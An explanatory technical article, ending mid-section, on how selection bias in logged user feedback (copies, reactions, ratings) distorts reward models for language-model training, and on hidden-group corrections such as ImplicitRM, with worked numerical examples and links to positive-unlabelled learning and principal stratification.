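# Hidden-group models for correcting selection bias in user feedback that trains language models

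## Why a log of user feedback misstates what users prefer

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Late in its training, developers adjust it towards answers that people like. They can learn what people like from paid annotators, or from a log of what users of the finished product copy, like and skip. Only some satisfied users do anything that the log records, and they are seldom a random sample of all satisfied users. Hidden-group models, which some papers call stratification models, are a statistical correction for this. They treat whether a user was satisfied and whether that user was inclined to act as separate unobserved facts, and estimate both from the log.

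### How human feedback trains a model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how much the user would like that response. They then adjust the language model, which RLHF papers call the policy, so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. The second stage uses the reward model's scores in place of users' judgments, so the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes.

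A common algorithm for the second stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs a further model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers (64 per question in the DeepSeekMath training run), the reward model scores each one, and the algorithm standardises the scores within the group:

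A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i and A_i is its advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each answer is therefore compared only with other answers to the same prompt. If nearly all of them get the same score, their advantages shrink towards zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the group then contributes almost nothing to the update, no matter how many of its answers were wrong.

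### Paid labels and logged behaviour

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. Most reward models learn from explicit feedback by paid annotators, which is expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and typically takes six weeks to deliver, and that larger efforts cost millions. Teams also need new labels as the model changes, because labels work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training pipeline built on the reactions of Meta AI's users, adds that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

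Users rarely rate answers, so asking them directly yields little data. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to use implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the product records in passing, such as copying, sharing or skipping an answer. The researchers recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers over 1,336 questions. A reward model that used these signals reached 64% accuracy, against 55% for one that used only the text. This is decent evidence that behaviour carries information about preference that the text lacks, though data from 59 paid workers in front of webcams differs greatly from a production log.

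Logs also let developers improve a model quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company Cursor turns user responses into rewards for its coding model and can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. They argue for using real users because people are much harder to simulate than computers.

A log can also hold explicit feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT that OpenAI added as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update. Users choose whether to press those buttons, so selection can distort this data too.

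### Preference, action and observed feedback

Wang and colleagues describe each logged case, a prompt with its response, by three variables. Preference, Y*, is 1 if the user is in fact satisfied with the response and 0 if not. Action, T, is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on that response (active) and 0 if not (passive). Observed feedback, Y, is what the log records. With copying as the feedback,

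Y = Y* × T

so a copy needs both satisfaction and action. T stands for a disposition, which makes it slightly odd at first sight. Someone who pastes every good answer into a document has T = 1 even for the bad answer that they leave alone. When Y = 1, both hidden variables must be 1, assuming that a copy does express satisfaction. When Y = 0, three of the four hidden groups (satisfied or not, active or passive) remain possible.

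Three probabilities go with the variables, each for a given prompt and response:

- the satisfaction probability p, that Y* = 1
- the feedback propensity t, that T = 1
- the feedback rate f, that Y = 1

If preference and action are independent given the prompt and response, f = p × t. If they are not, for example because delighted users are more likely to act, the second factor is the propensity to act among satisfied users only, and f = p × P(T = 1 given Y* = 1).

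Older work on recommender systems uses the same product of two factors. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, model a click as exposure times relevance, so a user clicks only on an item they have seen and find relevant. Exposure is the hidden second factor. A chatbot user has usually seen the answer, so for chatbots the second factor is mostly the user's inclination to give feedback.

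### One thousand answers

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 satisfy the user, and half of the satisfied users copy the answer. The log contains 300 answers that were copied and 700 that were not. A developer who treats the lack of a copy as dissatisfaction mislabels 300 of those 700 answers, or 43%, and estimates a satisfaction rate of 30% when the true rate is 60%. In the notation above, p = 0.6, t = 0.5 and f = 0.3, and the developer has mistaken f for p.

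Production systems do label data this way. Han and colleagues labelled a response 1 if it received a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji, and 0 otherwise. Only about 0.1% of messages get the reaction, so the zeros presumably include a great many answers that users liked. For training, the team raised the share of positives to 10% of a million examples, but a 0 still meant only that a response had no Love reaction. They acknowledge that the reaction is a proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. Their reward model predicts the proxy well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the Love rate in live tests of ten versions of the chatbot. This is evidence about f but does not settle p, because a change in t would also move the Love rate.

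The other fault of the log is that the chance of acting differs between cases. Wang and colleagues contrast factual questions, where users copy good answers to keep them, with open conversation, where users rarely copy anything however pleased they are. Suppose the 1,000 answers split evenly between the two, with the totals as before:

| | Factual questions | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 500 | 500 |
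| Satisfied users | 300 | 300 |
| Satisfied users who copy | 270 | 30 |
| p | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| t | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| f | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Satisfied users among those who do not copy | 30 of 230 (13%) | 270 of 470 (57%) |

Users are equally satisfied with factual and conversational answers, but they copy the factual ones nine times as often. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer, that is a fairly good sign that it failed, whereas for a conversational answer the odds of failure are closer to even. Knowing how often satisfied users copy on average does not help much. A developer who learned that half of all satisfied users copy, and therefore doubled both copy rates to estimate satisfaction, would get 1.08 for factual answers and 0.12 for conversational ones. The first is impossible as a probability, and the second is a fifth of the true satisfaction rate.

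Selection bias is error that arises because the cases with feedback differ systematically from the cases without it. Han and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this bias. Love reactions clustered in companionship-style chats, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation, on a warm note. The chatbot may have been better at those things, or people in those conversations may be more willing to press a heart, and the reaction counts fit either explanation.

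Ratings also suffer from selection bias. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) note that users often rate less than a few percent of interactions, and that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. They cite a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to its ratings and 83% after correction. Because the corrected figure is itself an estimate, the 49-point gap indicates how large the bias may be but is not a measured error.

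### The statistical terms

Statisticians met these problems long before chatbots, and three of their terms recur in the literature on feedback.

Positive-unlabelled data contain some confirmed positives and no confirmed negatives. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an everyday example. A record lists only diagnosed diseases, so a patient whose record does not mention diabetes may be healthy or may have undiagnosed diabetes. A log of copies has the same form, with copied answers in place of diagnosed patients. Negatives can also be lost when results are stored. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) observes that doctors test both ill and healthy people but may file only the positive results. Similarly, when an active user judges an answer to be bad, the log has no entry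 for that judgement.

Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Song ratings are one example. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed 5,400 users of a Yahoo internet radio service, and 64.85% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. The researchers then had the same users rate ten songs picked at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than among the ratings users had chosen to give, partly because the service let listeners steer their stations towards music they already liked.

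Volunteered ratings made the radio listeners look more pleased than they were, but made the users in Morandi and Viswanathan's case look less pleased. The direction of the bias depends on the product, so no general rule will correct it. In a log that records only copies, data are missing not at random, because the log can show that Y* is 1 but never that it is 0. Saito and colleagues use "missing not at random" somewhat more loosely, for any setting in which propensities vary so that clicks are not proportional to relevance.

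"Selected completely at random" is the assumption that every positive case has the same chance of being labeled. A clinic would meet this assumption if it tested all its patients, filed only the positive results, and then lost a random third of them to a computer fault. The remaining diagnoses would be a fair sample of the patients who are ill. Real diagnoses don't meet the assumption because, as Bekker and Davis point out, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are and on the person's social and economic position.

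The assumption is popular because it makes the problem easy. If t is the same everywhere, f is a fixed multiple of p, so ranking answers by f gives the same order as ranking them by p, and anyone who knows the multiple can divide f by it to recover p exactly. The assumption holds in the first version of the 1,000 answers if every satisfied user had the same one-in-two chance of copying, but it fails in the version with two kinds of answer.

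### What the error does to the policy

The two faults do not do equal harm under GRPO. Consider four answers to one prompt, again with invented numbers. One set of advantages comes from a reward model that returns p, the other from a reward model that has learned f from the log:

| Answer | p | Advantage from p | t | f | Advantage from f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.33 |
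| B | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.2 | 0.14 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.6 | 0.30 | +1.67 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.6 | 0.18 | −0.33 |

If t had been 0.5 for all four, every reward would have been half as large, and so would the group's mean and standard deviation. The factor of 0.5 cancels, so the advantages from f equal those from p. Mistaking silence for dissatisfaction would then not have harmed the policy, at least if the reward model estimated f perfectly. In practice, its estimates will be noisy. When only one message in 1,000 gets a reaction, the differences in f are tiny, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the noise along with the signal.

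When propensities vary, training favors the wrong answer. Answer A satisfies nine users in ten but gets a negative advantage, while C, which satisfies half of them, is the only answer that training makes more likely. The propensities might vary because A and B explain something in prose, while C and D are snippets that users can paste.

A difference in t between factual questions and conversation cancels in GRPO if t is the same for all answers to any one prompt, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. The difference can still do harm indirectly, since a reward model trained on data in which factual-sounding text received most of the copies may score a factual-sounding reply too highly in a conversation. But the direct harm comes from differences in t among answers to the same prompt, so a correction that estimated a single t for each topic would leave the wrong order of A,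 B, C and D unchanged.

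## Defining the hidden groups

To restore the order of answers A to D, a correction must allow t to differ between responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues attempt this with a method they call ImplicitRM. It divides logged cases into four groups, which they adapted from a recommender model:

| Group | Y* | T | Y | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive-active | 1 | 1 | 1 | A user copies a good answer into a document |
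| Negative-active | 0 | 1 | 0 | The same user leaves a bad answer alone |
| Positive-passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | A user enjoys a conversation and copies nothing |
| Negative-passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | A user dislikes a reply, and would not have copied a good one either |

Only the positive-active group leaves a mark in the log. If preference and action are independent given the prompt and response, the four groups have probabilities p × t, (1 − p) × t, p × (1 − t) and (1 − p) × (1 − t), in the order of the table. For the 1,000 invented answers, half factual and half conversational, this gives:

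| Group | Factual questions | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive-active | 270 | 30 |
| Negative-active | 180 | 20 |
| Positive-passive | 30 | 270 |
| Negative-passive | 20 | 180 |

The log contains the first row and, for each kind of answer, the sum of the other three rows. Most of the 230 uncopied factual answers are negative-active, while the largest group among the 470 uncopied conversational answers is positive-passive. ImplicitRM estimates the probability that each uncopied case belongs to each of the three silent groups, and trains the reward model on those probabilities instead of labeling every uncopied case 0. Only the positive-passive probability matters for the reward model, because the other two groups both consist of dissatisfied users.

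### No accidental positives

The equation Y = Y* × T implies that nobody copies an answer they dislike, so ImplicitRM places every copied answer in the positive-active group with certainty. Wang and colleagues list misclicks as a limitation. People also copy bad answers on purpose, for instance to show a colleague the mistake or to ask another chatbot to fix it.

If dissatisfied users copy at some rate e, the feedback rate becomes

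f = p × t + (1 − p) × e

Suppose e is 2% for both kinds of answer in the example. Each kind has 200 dissatisfied users, so each gains four accidental copies. Those four make up 1.5% of all copies for factual answers, which have 270 genuine copies, but 12% for conversational answers, which have only 30. Accidental positives therefore distort the feedback most where few satisfied users act, which is also where it needs the most correction. About one message in 1,000 receives a Love reaction, so if one message in 10,000 received one through a stray tap, accidents would account for a tenth of all positives.

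### Preference independent of action

Wang and colleagues also assume that T is independent of Y* given the prompt and response. This means that, among all the people who might receive a given response to a given prompt, the satisfied and the dissatisfied are equally disposed to act. But t can vary by any amount from one response to another.

Strong feeling creates such a link. The radio listeners whom Marlin and colleagues surveyed said they rate songs they love or hate far more often than songs that leave them cold. In an invented example with copying, 100 users see the same answer:

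| | Users | Disposed to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delighted | 20 | 18 |
| Mildly satisfied | 40 | 6 |
| Dissatisfied | 40 | 4 |

Here p is 0.6 and t is 0.28. Under independence f would be 0.17, but 24 users copy the answer, so f is 0.24. If a team learns from a survey that 28% of users are inclined to copy things and divides 0.24 by 0.28, it will wrongly conclude that 86% of users were satisfied. It needed to divide by the propensity among satisfied users alone, which is 24 out of 60, or 0.4. That gives the correct value of 0.6.

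So a model that wrongly assumes independence can still arrive at the right p if t means the propensity of satisfied users. Dissatisfied users don't copy the answer whether they are active or passive, so their disposition has no effect on the log. The model will misjudge how they divide between the two groups, but this error doesn't harm the reward model. Nobody can test the independence assumption with the log alone, because the log would be identical if 40 dissatisfied users had been disposed to act instead of four.

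The simulated data in Wang and colleagues' experiments violate the independence assumption that their proof requires. Satisfied users act with probability 1 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.5, and the researchers then adjust how much of the positive feedback is visible. The simulated log is still the same as it would have been if the assumption held.

Strong feeling has a second effect that is harder to avoid. Suppose one answer delights 40% of users and displeases the rest, while another mildly satisfies 80%. At the copying rates in the table (90% of delighted users and 15% of mildly satisfied ones), the divisive answer gets f = 0.36 and the other gets f = 0.12. The divisive answer is copied three times as often although it satisfies half as many people. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the developer wants, since the copy rate partly reflects how much users liked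 an answer, which a yes-or-no Y* does not record. Wang and colleagues discard this information when they cut each dataset's rating scale at the median to turn ratings into 1s and 0s. If the target is the share of satisfied users, the logged copies rank the two answers in the wrong order, and the model can correct this only by learning that t is six times higher for the divisive one.

### The original meaning of principal stratification

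Wang and colleagues describe the four groups as a principal stratification. Frangakis and Rubin coined that term in 2002 for a problem in medical trials. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, explains it with an invented trial of a drug, in which some patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. He divides the patients by what would happen to them with the drug and without it:

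| Would survive | Share of patients | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Only with the drug | 40% | 600 | undefined |
| Only without the drug | 20% | undefined | 800 |
| Neither way | 20% | undefined | undefined |

The drug raises quality of life by 200 points among patients who would survive in either arm, the only patients whose quality of life can be compared between arms. Researchers who compared all the survivors would find an average of 700 with the drug and 750 without, and might conclude that the drug slightly lowers quality of life. The average is lower with the drug because two thirds of the treated survivors are frail patients whom the drug kept alive.

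A principal stratum is a set of patients who share a pair of potential outcomes, meaning the outcomes they would have under each treatment. The lecture slides *Principal Stratification* (2018) explain that strata are useful because treatment can't move anyone from one stratum to another. It can move patients between groups defined by actual survival, since it affects who survives.

ImplicitRM defines its groups by two variables, satisfaction and disposition to act, for one response, whereas Rubin's strata pair two values of the same variable under two treatments. ImplicitRM has no treatment. If the response is counted as one, the groups lack the key property of Rubin's strata, that treatment doesn't change which stratum a person belongs to. A better response moves an active user from the negative-active group to the positive-active one.

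It is possible to bring the two closer by taking satisfaction as the treatment and copying as the outcome. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, points out that when cause and effect are both binary, every individual must belong to one of four response types. Applied to copying, they are:

| Would copy if dissatisfied | Would copy if satisfied | In ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Passive (T = 0) |
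| No | Yes | Active (T = 1) |
| Yes | No | Ruled out |
| Yes | Yes | Ruled out |

The assumption of no accidental positives removes the last two types, leaving a principal stratification with two strata. Splitting each stratum by whether the user was satisfied gives the four groups. For a dissatisfied user who did nothing, T = 1 then means that the user would have copied the answer had it satisfied them.

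Even in this form, ImplicitRM differs from Rubin's trial because satisfaction isn't assigned at random and the log doesn't record it. In the trial, a random draw decides who gets the drug, so in expectation half of each stratum lands in each arm, and the researchers know who received what. ImplicitRM has to rely on the independence assumption instead of a random draw. A method that works for principal strata in randomised trials may therefore fail here.

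Pearl also asks researchers to say whether the strata are their goal or a tool. Rubin's always-surviving patients are the goal, because his question makes sense only for them. A reward model should reflect all users, including passive ones, so here the strata are a tool. A team that estimated only its active users' satisfaction would answer a narrower question than the one it started with.

### Groups by topic

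A simpler choice is to group cases by topic and assume that t is constant within each topic. The topic is visible, so only satisfaction and action remain hidden. People can check the grouping by reading a sample of conversations. In the 1,000 answers, a team that knew t was 0.9 for factual questions and 0.1 for conversation would divide 0.54 by 0.9 and 0.06 by 0.1, and get the correct 0.6 for both. Product teams often need only an estimate of satisfaction by topic.

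Topics are too coarse for training, though, because a correction by topic can't reorder the answers to a single prompt. Finer visible groups, such as topic combined with answer length or the presence of code, would help, but each group would contain fewer cases.

### Hidden classes of user

Users also differ in ways that affect both what they ask and what they like. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people would. A reward model trained on their feedback may learn that jargon is good in medical answers, when in fact experts like jargon and ask most of the hard medical questions. Statisticians call this confounding because a hidden variable, expertise, influences both the prompt and the preference.

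Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters with a public dataset in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. They varied how closely a labeler's objective matched the type of prompt, and they gave the reward models the objective behind each label. When the match was perfect, all three models they trained scored just under 55% on cases that broke the pattern, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set judged for helpfulness, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as they loosened the match. Learning from a log is harder than in this experiment because real users' objectives are unknown.

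Confounding would arise even if every user gave feedback, so a perfect correction for silence would leave it in place. The reverse holds for models that focus on differences in taste: they can describe the tastes well and still leave the selection bias in place. EM-DPO, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, is a good example. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. EM-DPO assumes that annotators belong to a fixed number of hidden types and starts with one copy of the language model for each type. It then alternates between two steps:

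- For each annotator, it calculates the probability of each type from how well that type's model predicts all of the annotator's choices.
- It sets each type's share of the population to the average of those probabilities, and retrains each model with every annotator's choices weighted by the probability that the annotator is of that type.

Both steps use only the choices people made. EM-DPO doesn't model the chance that someone makes a choice, and it assumes that prompts are unrelated to a person's type. Both simplifications are reasonable for paid annotators, who judge whatever prompts they receive, but users of a product write their own prompts and usually give no feedback. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) relaxes the assumption about prompts by letting the share of each type depend on the prompt, so that experts can be more common for medical questions. Like EM-DPO, it still fits only the recorded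 comparisons.

Suppose a product has 500 professional and 500 casual users, who all ask the same question. Active users press thumbs-up if they are satisfied and thumbs-down if they are not, so the log contains negative feedback, unlike a log that records only when users copy an answer. No user's propensity to give feedback depends on the answer.

| | Professionals | Casual users | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
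| Satisfied by a detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Satisfied by a brief answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Propensity to give feedback | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Users who give feedback | 400 | 50 | 450 |

Even if a mixture model recovers both sets of tastes perfectly, it will estimate that 89% of users are professionals, because 400 of the 450 people in its data are. Weighting by those shares gives an average satisfaction of 0.83 for the detailed answer and 0.54 for the brief one, but across all users the brief answer satisfies more people, 0.7 against 0.6. A model that also estimates each class's response rate can divide 400 by 0.8 and 50 by 0.1, recover the 500 users in each class, and rank the brief answer first. A mixture model corrects selection bias only if it includes these response rates. Even then, it can't correct for a class of users who never respond, because the data contain nothing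 about their tastes.

Marlin and colleagues built such a combination for their radio service. One part of their model places each listener in a hidden cluster with its own probabilities of giving each song one to five stars. The other part, CPT-v, models which ratings are missing. They chose it to reflect the survey finding that listeners' opinions of a song affect whether they rate it. If ratings were missing at random, this part would drop out of the calculation and they could ignore it, but adding it significantly improved predictions of how listeners rated randomly chosen songs. This is better evidence than a simulation can give because real listeners chose what to rate. Unlike a log of copies, though, song ratings include dislikes.

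Hidden classes are also hard to recover. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one comparison between two responses from each user is not enough to recover them, however many users there are. Their counterexample is a population in which half the users have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every comparison then splits 50:50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. They show that one choice among three responses per user is enough, under mild conditions and with a simple linear model of preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that EM-DPO lacks guarantees and that identifying the types requires additional assumptions. A copy is a weaker signal than a comparison, so a team that wants to recover hidden classes from a log of copies will probably need many cases from each user, linked over time.

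### When the bias changes the ranking

How much of this machinery a team needs depends on whether t varies between prompts or between responses to the same prompt. For two responses A and B to one prompt,

f_A / f_B = (p_A / p_B) × (t_A / t_B)

If the propensity depends only on the prompt, the last ratio is 1 and the order stays correct. Wang and colleagues contrast knowledge questions with open dialogue. That difference depends largely on the prompt, so it mostly cancels in GRPO.

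Prompt-level propensity does not affect reward models trained on pairs of responses, for a related reason. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. Since log f = log p + log t, a t that depends only on the prompt adds such a function.

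Prompt-level propensity matters once developers add other terms to the reward. Suppose a conversational prompt has t = 0.1 and two replies with p = 0.9 and p = 0.5. Their feedback rates f are 0.09 and 0.05, a gap of 0.04. If a separate brevity score is 0.1 higher for the worse reply, that reply gets the higher total reward, which would not happen with the true gap of 0.4. On a factual prompt with t = 0.9 and the same values of p, the gap in f is 0.36, so the better reply gets the higher total reward. Relative to feedback, the brevity score has nine times as much weight on the conversational prompt as on the factual one.

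A propensity that depends on the response can reverse the order by itself. Suppose a short answer satisfies 80% of users, but they read it, remember it and move on, so t is 0.2. A long answer satisfies 50%, but it is too long to remember, so t is 0.8.

| | p | t | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Long answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The short answer is 1.6 times as likely as the long one to satisfy a user, but a satisfied user is four times as likely to copy the long one. A policy trained on f would therefore move towards long answers. The team would see the copy rate rise from 16% to 40% while satisfaction fell from 80% to 50%.

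The formula also gives a rough check on whether feedback rates can rank two answers. If a team can establish that propensities for answers to the same prompt never differ by more than a factor of R, then an answer whose f is more than R times another's must also have a higher p. With R = 2, an answer with a copy rate of 0.30 must have a higher p than one with a rate of 0.10, but not necessarily a higher p than one with a rate of 0.20. The propensities of answers A to D differ by up to a factor of three, and no two of their feedback rates are that far apart, so the log alone couldn't safely rank any pair of them.

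ImplicitRM could in principle handle response-level propensity, since it estimates t from the prompt and response together. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't show that it does, because their appendix describes a simulation in which every satisfied case in a dataset has the same chance of showing up as feedback. The simulated log therefore contains many false negatives but no reversals like the one between the short and the long answer.

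A team can also have a response-level problem when nothing in the responses obviously causes it. In the example of professionals and casual users, each person has the same propensity whichever answer they see. Yet if the product logged only copies, f would be 0.375 for the detailed answer and 0.245 for the brief one, the reverse of their true order. The users whom the detailed answer satisfies are mostly professionals, so the propensity among satisfied users is 0.63 for that answer and 0.35 for the brief one. A team would miss this if it only checked that formatting and length don't affect copying. It would have to know who its active users are and whether their tastes differ from everyone else's.

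## Fitting the groups and the reward model together

ImplicitRM has to estimate p and t for every logged case without observing Y* or T. It repeatedly uses its current estimates to compute the probability that each silent case belongs to each hidden group, then uses those probabilities as training labels to improve the estimates.

### One pass through the procedure

Wang and colleagues first join the prompt and response from each case into one text, run it through a pretrained language model, and keep the model's internal state at the end of the text. This state, called an embedding, is a long list of numbers that summarises the text. Training changes only the two small networks described below and leaves the language model frozen, so a team can compute each embedding once and store it. In the main experiments the language model was FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which is itself a reward model, so its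 embeddings probably contain a good deal of information about what people like even before any training on the log.

Two small neural networks read the embedding. One outputs an estimate of p and the other an estimate of t. They have the same design, with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units and a single output. Each training step takes a batch of cases and goes as follows:

1. Compute p and t for each case with the current networks.
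2. Compute the probability of each hidden group from p, t and whether the user copied the answer.
3. Hold those probabilities fixed.
4. Compute a loss for each network, with the group probabilities as weights.
5. Adjust both networks slightly to reduce their losses.

After training, the language model and the p network together form the reward model. RLHF has no use for the t network.

### Group probabilities for a silent case

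A copied answer belongs to the positive-active group with probability 1. For a silent case, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a group as the probability of that group and silence together, divided by the probability of silence. Users in the other three groups are always silent, so the numerator is simply the group's own probability. The denominator is the probability that the user doesn't copy, 1 − p × t. Hence:

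- positive-passive: p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)
- negative-active: (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)
- negative-passive: (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose the networks currently give p = 0.7 and t = 0.4 for an answer that the user didn't copy. The probability of silence is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72.

| Group | Before seeing the log | Given silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive-active | 0.28 | 0 |
| Positive-passive | 0.42 | 0.583 |
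| Negative-active | 0.12 | 0.167 |
| Negative-passive | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The training target for p is the total probability of the two satisfied groups, here 0.583. The naive method, which treats silence as dissatisfaction, would use 0. The target for t is the total probability of the two active groups, here 0.167.

Silence therefore lowers both estimates, but it lowers p far less than under the naive method. The size of the update depends on the gap between the estimate and its target, which is 0.117 for ImplicitRM and 0.7 for the naive method. The ratio of the first gap to the second always equals the negative-active probability (0.167 here). This makes sense because silence is evidence against an answer only if the user would have copied a good one. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the negative-active group makes up 78% of the uncopied factual answers and 4% of the uncopied conversational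 ones. With correct estimates, an uncopied factual answer would lower its score about 18 times as much as an uncopied conversational answer would.

Wang and colleagues misprint two of the formulas. They give the negative-active group the numerator p(1 − t), which belongs to the positive-passive group, and the positive-passive group p × t, which is the probability of a copy. With these formulas, the three probabilities in the worked case add up to 1.22 instead of 1. *ReCRec* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct formulas for the recommender model that ImplicitRM adapts. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also lists an "action indicator" among its inputs, which no log of copies contains and no step of the algorithm uses.

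### The likelihood and its lower bound

Wang and colleagues derive the losses from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The quantity to maximise is the average log-likelihood,

L = average over cases of log P(Y | x)

where x is the prompt and response. They call it intractable to maximise directly, because Y depends on two hidden variables, and they maximise a lower bound on it instead.

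To get the bound, write the probability of the observed feedback as a sum over the four hidden groups g, and choose any weights q(g) that add up to 1. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log P(Y | x) ≥ Σ q(g) log P(Y, g | x) − Σ q(g) log q(g)

The first sum measures how probable the complete record, including the hidden variables, is under the model, averaged over the possible groups. The second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the weights, which increases as the weights are spread more evenly.

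The two sides are equal when q is the set of Bayes probabilities from the previous section. In the worked case, the left side is log 0.72 = −0.33. With the Bayes probabilities as weights, the first sum is −1.29 and the entropy is 0.96, for a total of −0.33. Equal weights of one third on the silent groups would give −1.57 + 1.10 = −0.47, a looser bound.

The entropy doesn't change while the weights are fixed, so it doesn't affect the update. Wang and colleagues leave it out of the bound in their theorem. The result is still a lower bound, but a loose one (−1.29 instead of −0.33 here).

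If preference and action are independent given the prompt and response, the remaining logarithm splits into three parts:

log P(Y, g | x) = log P(Y | Y*, T) + log P(Y* | x) + log P(T | x)

The first part is zero for every group with any weight, because Y* and T together determine what the log records. The second part involves only p and the third only t. Each network therefore gets its own loss:

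loss for p = −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

loss for t = −[v log t + (1 − v) log(1 − t)]

Here w is the combined probability of the two satisfied groups, and v is the combined probability of the two active groups. Both equal 1 for a copied answer. For the silent case above, w = 0.583 and v = 0.167. Each loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no label, except that the label can be a fraction.

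### Expectation-maximisation, and a shortcut

Statisticians usually fit models of this kind by expectation-maximisation (EM). Like EM-DPO, it alternates between computing the probabilities of the hidden variables and refitting the parameters with those probabilities as weights. The first step makes the lower bound equal to the likelihood and the second raises the bound, so each full round can't lower the likelihood. Lin and colleagues present their model in these two steps, with exposure to an item in place of the disposition to act.

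Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, had already used EM to fit a classifier and a propensity model together from positive-unlabelled data. Their target for an unlabelled case is also p(1 − t)/(1 − pt). But they define the propensity only for positive cases, and they weight each case by its probability of being positive when they train the propensity model. Their method doesn't use the disposition of dissatisfied users, so unlike ImplicitRM, it doesn't need preference and action to be independent.

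ImplicitRM doesn't refit its networks fully in each round. It takes one small step on a batch and then recomputes the group probabilities. A short calculation, which Wang and colleagues don't give, shows that this makes the lower bound unnecessary. For a silent case, with w held fixed at its current value, the slope of the p loss with respect to p is

−w/p + (1 − w)/(1 − p) = t / (1 − pt)

The exact negative log-likelihood of the same case is −log(1 − pt), and its slope with respect to p is also t/(1 − pt). The slopes with respect to t match too, as do both slopes for copied cases. So apart from a small smoothing constant, each step of ImplicitRM is a gradient step on the likelihood that Wang and colleagues call intractable. A team can get the same updates by multiplying the two networks' outputs and training the product to predict copies.

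Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) take this direct approach in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, using one logistic regression for the class and another for the propensity. They report that this method and a related alternating scheme perform as well as or better than existing methods based on EM. The direct version takes less code and has no group formulas to get wrong. A team that prefers the version with groups can compare the gradients of the two versions on one batch. If they differ by more than the smoothing constant explains, there is a mistake in the code.

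The group probabilities are still useful for inspecting individual cases after training. But the equivalence also means that training depends only on how well the product p × t predicts copies, not on whether p and t are each accurate.

### The unbiasedness theorem

Wang and colleagues call their reward models unbiased on the strength of a theorem. It compares the loss for p with an ideal loss, the cross-entropy that a team would compute if it knew Y* for every case. The theorem states that if the group probabilities equal the true ones, the expected value of the loss for p equals the ideal loss. The proof, which originates with Lin and colleagues, is short:

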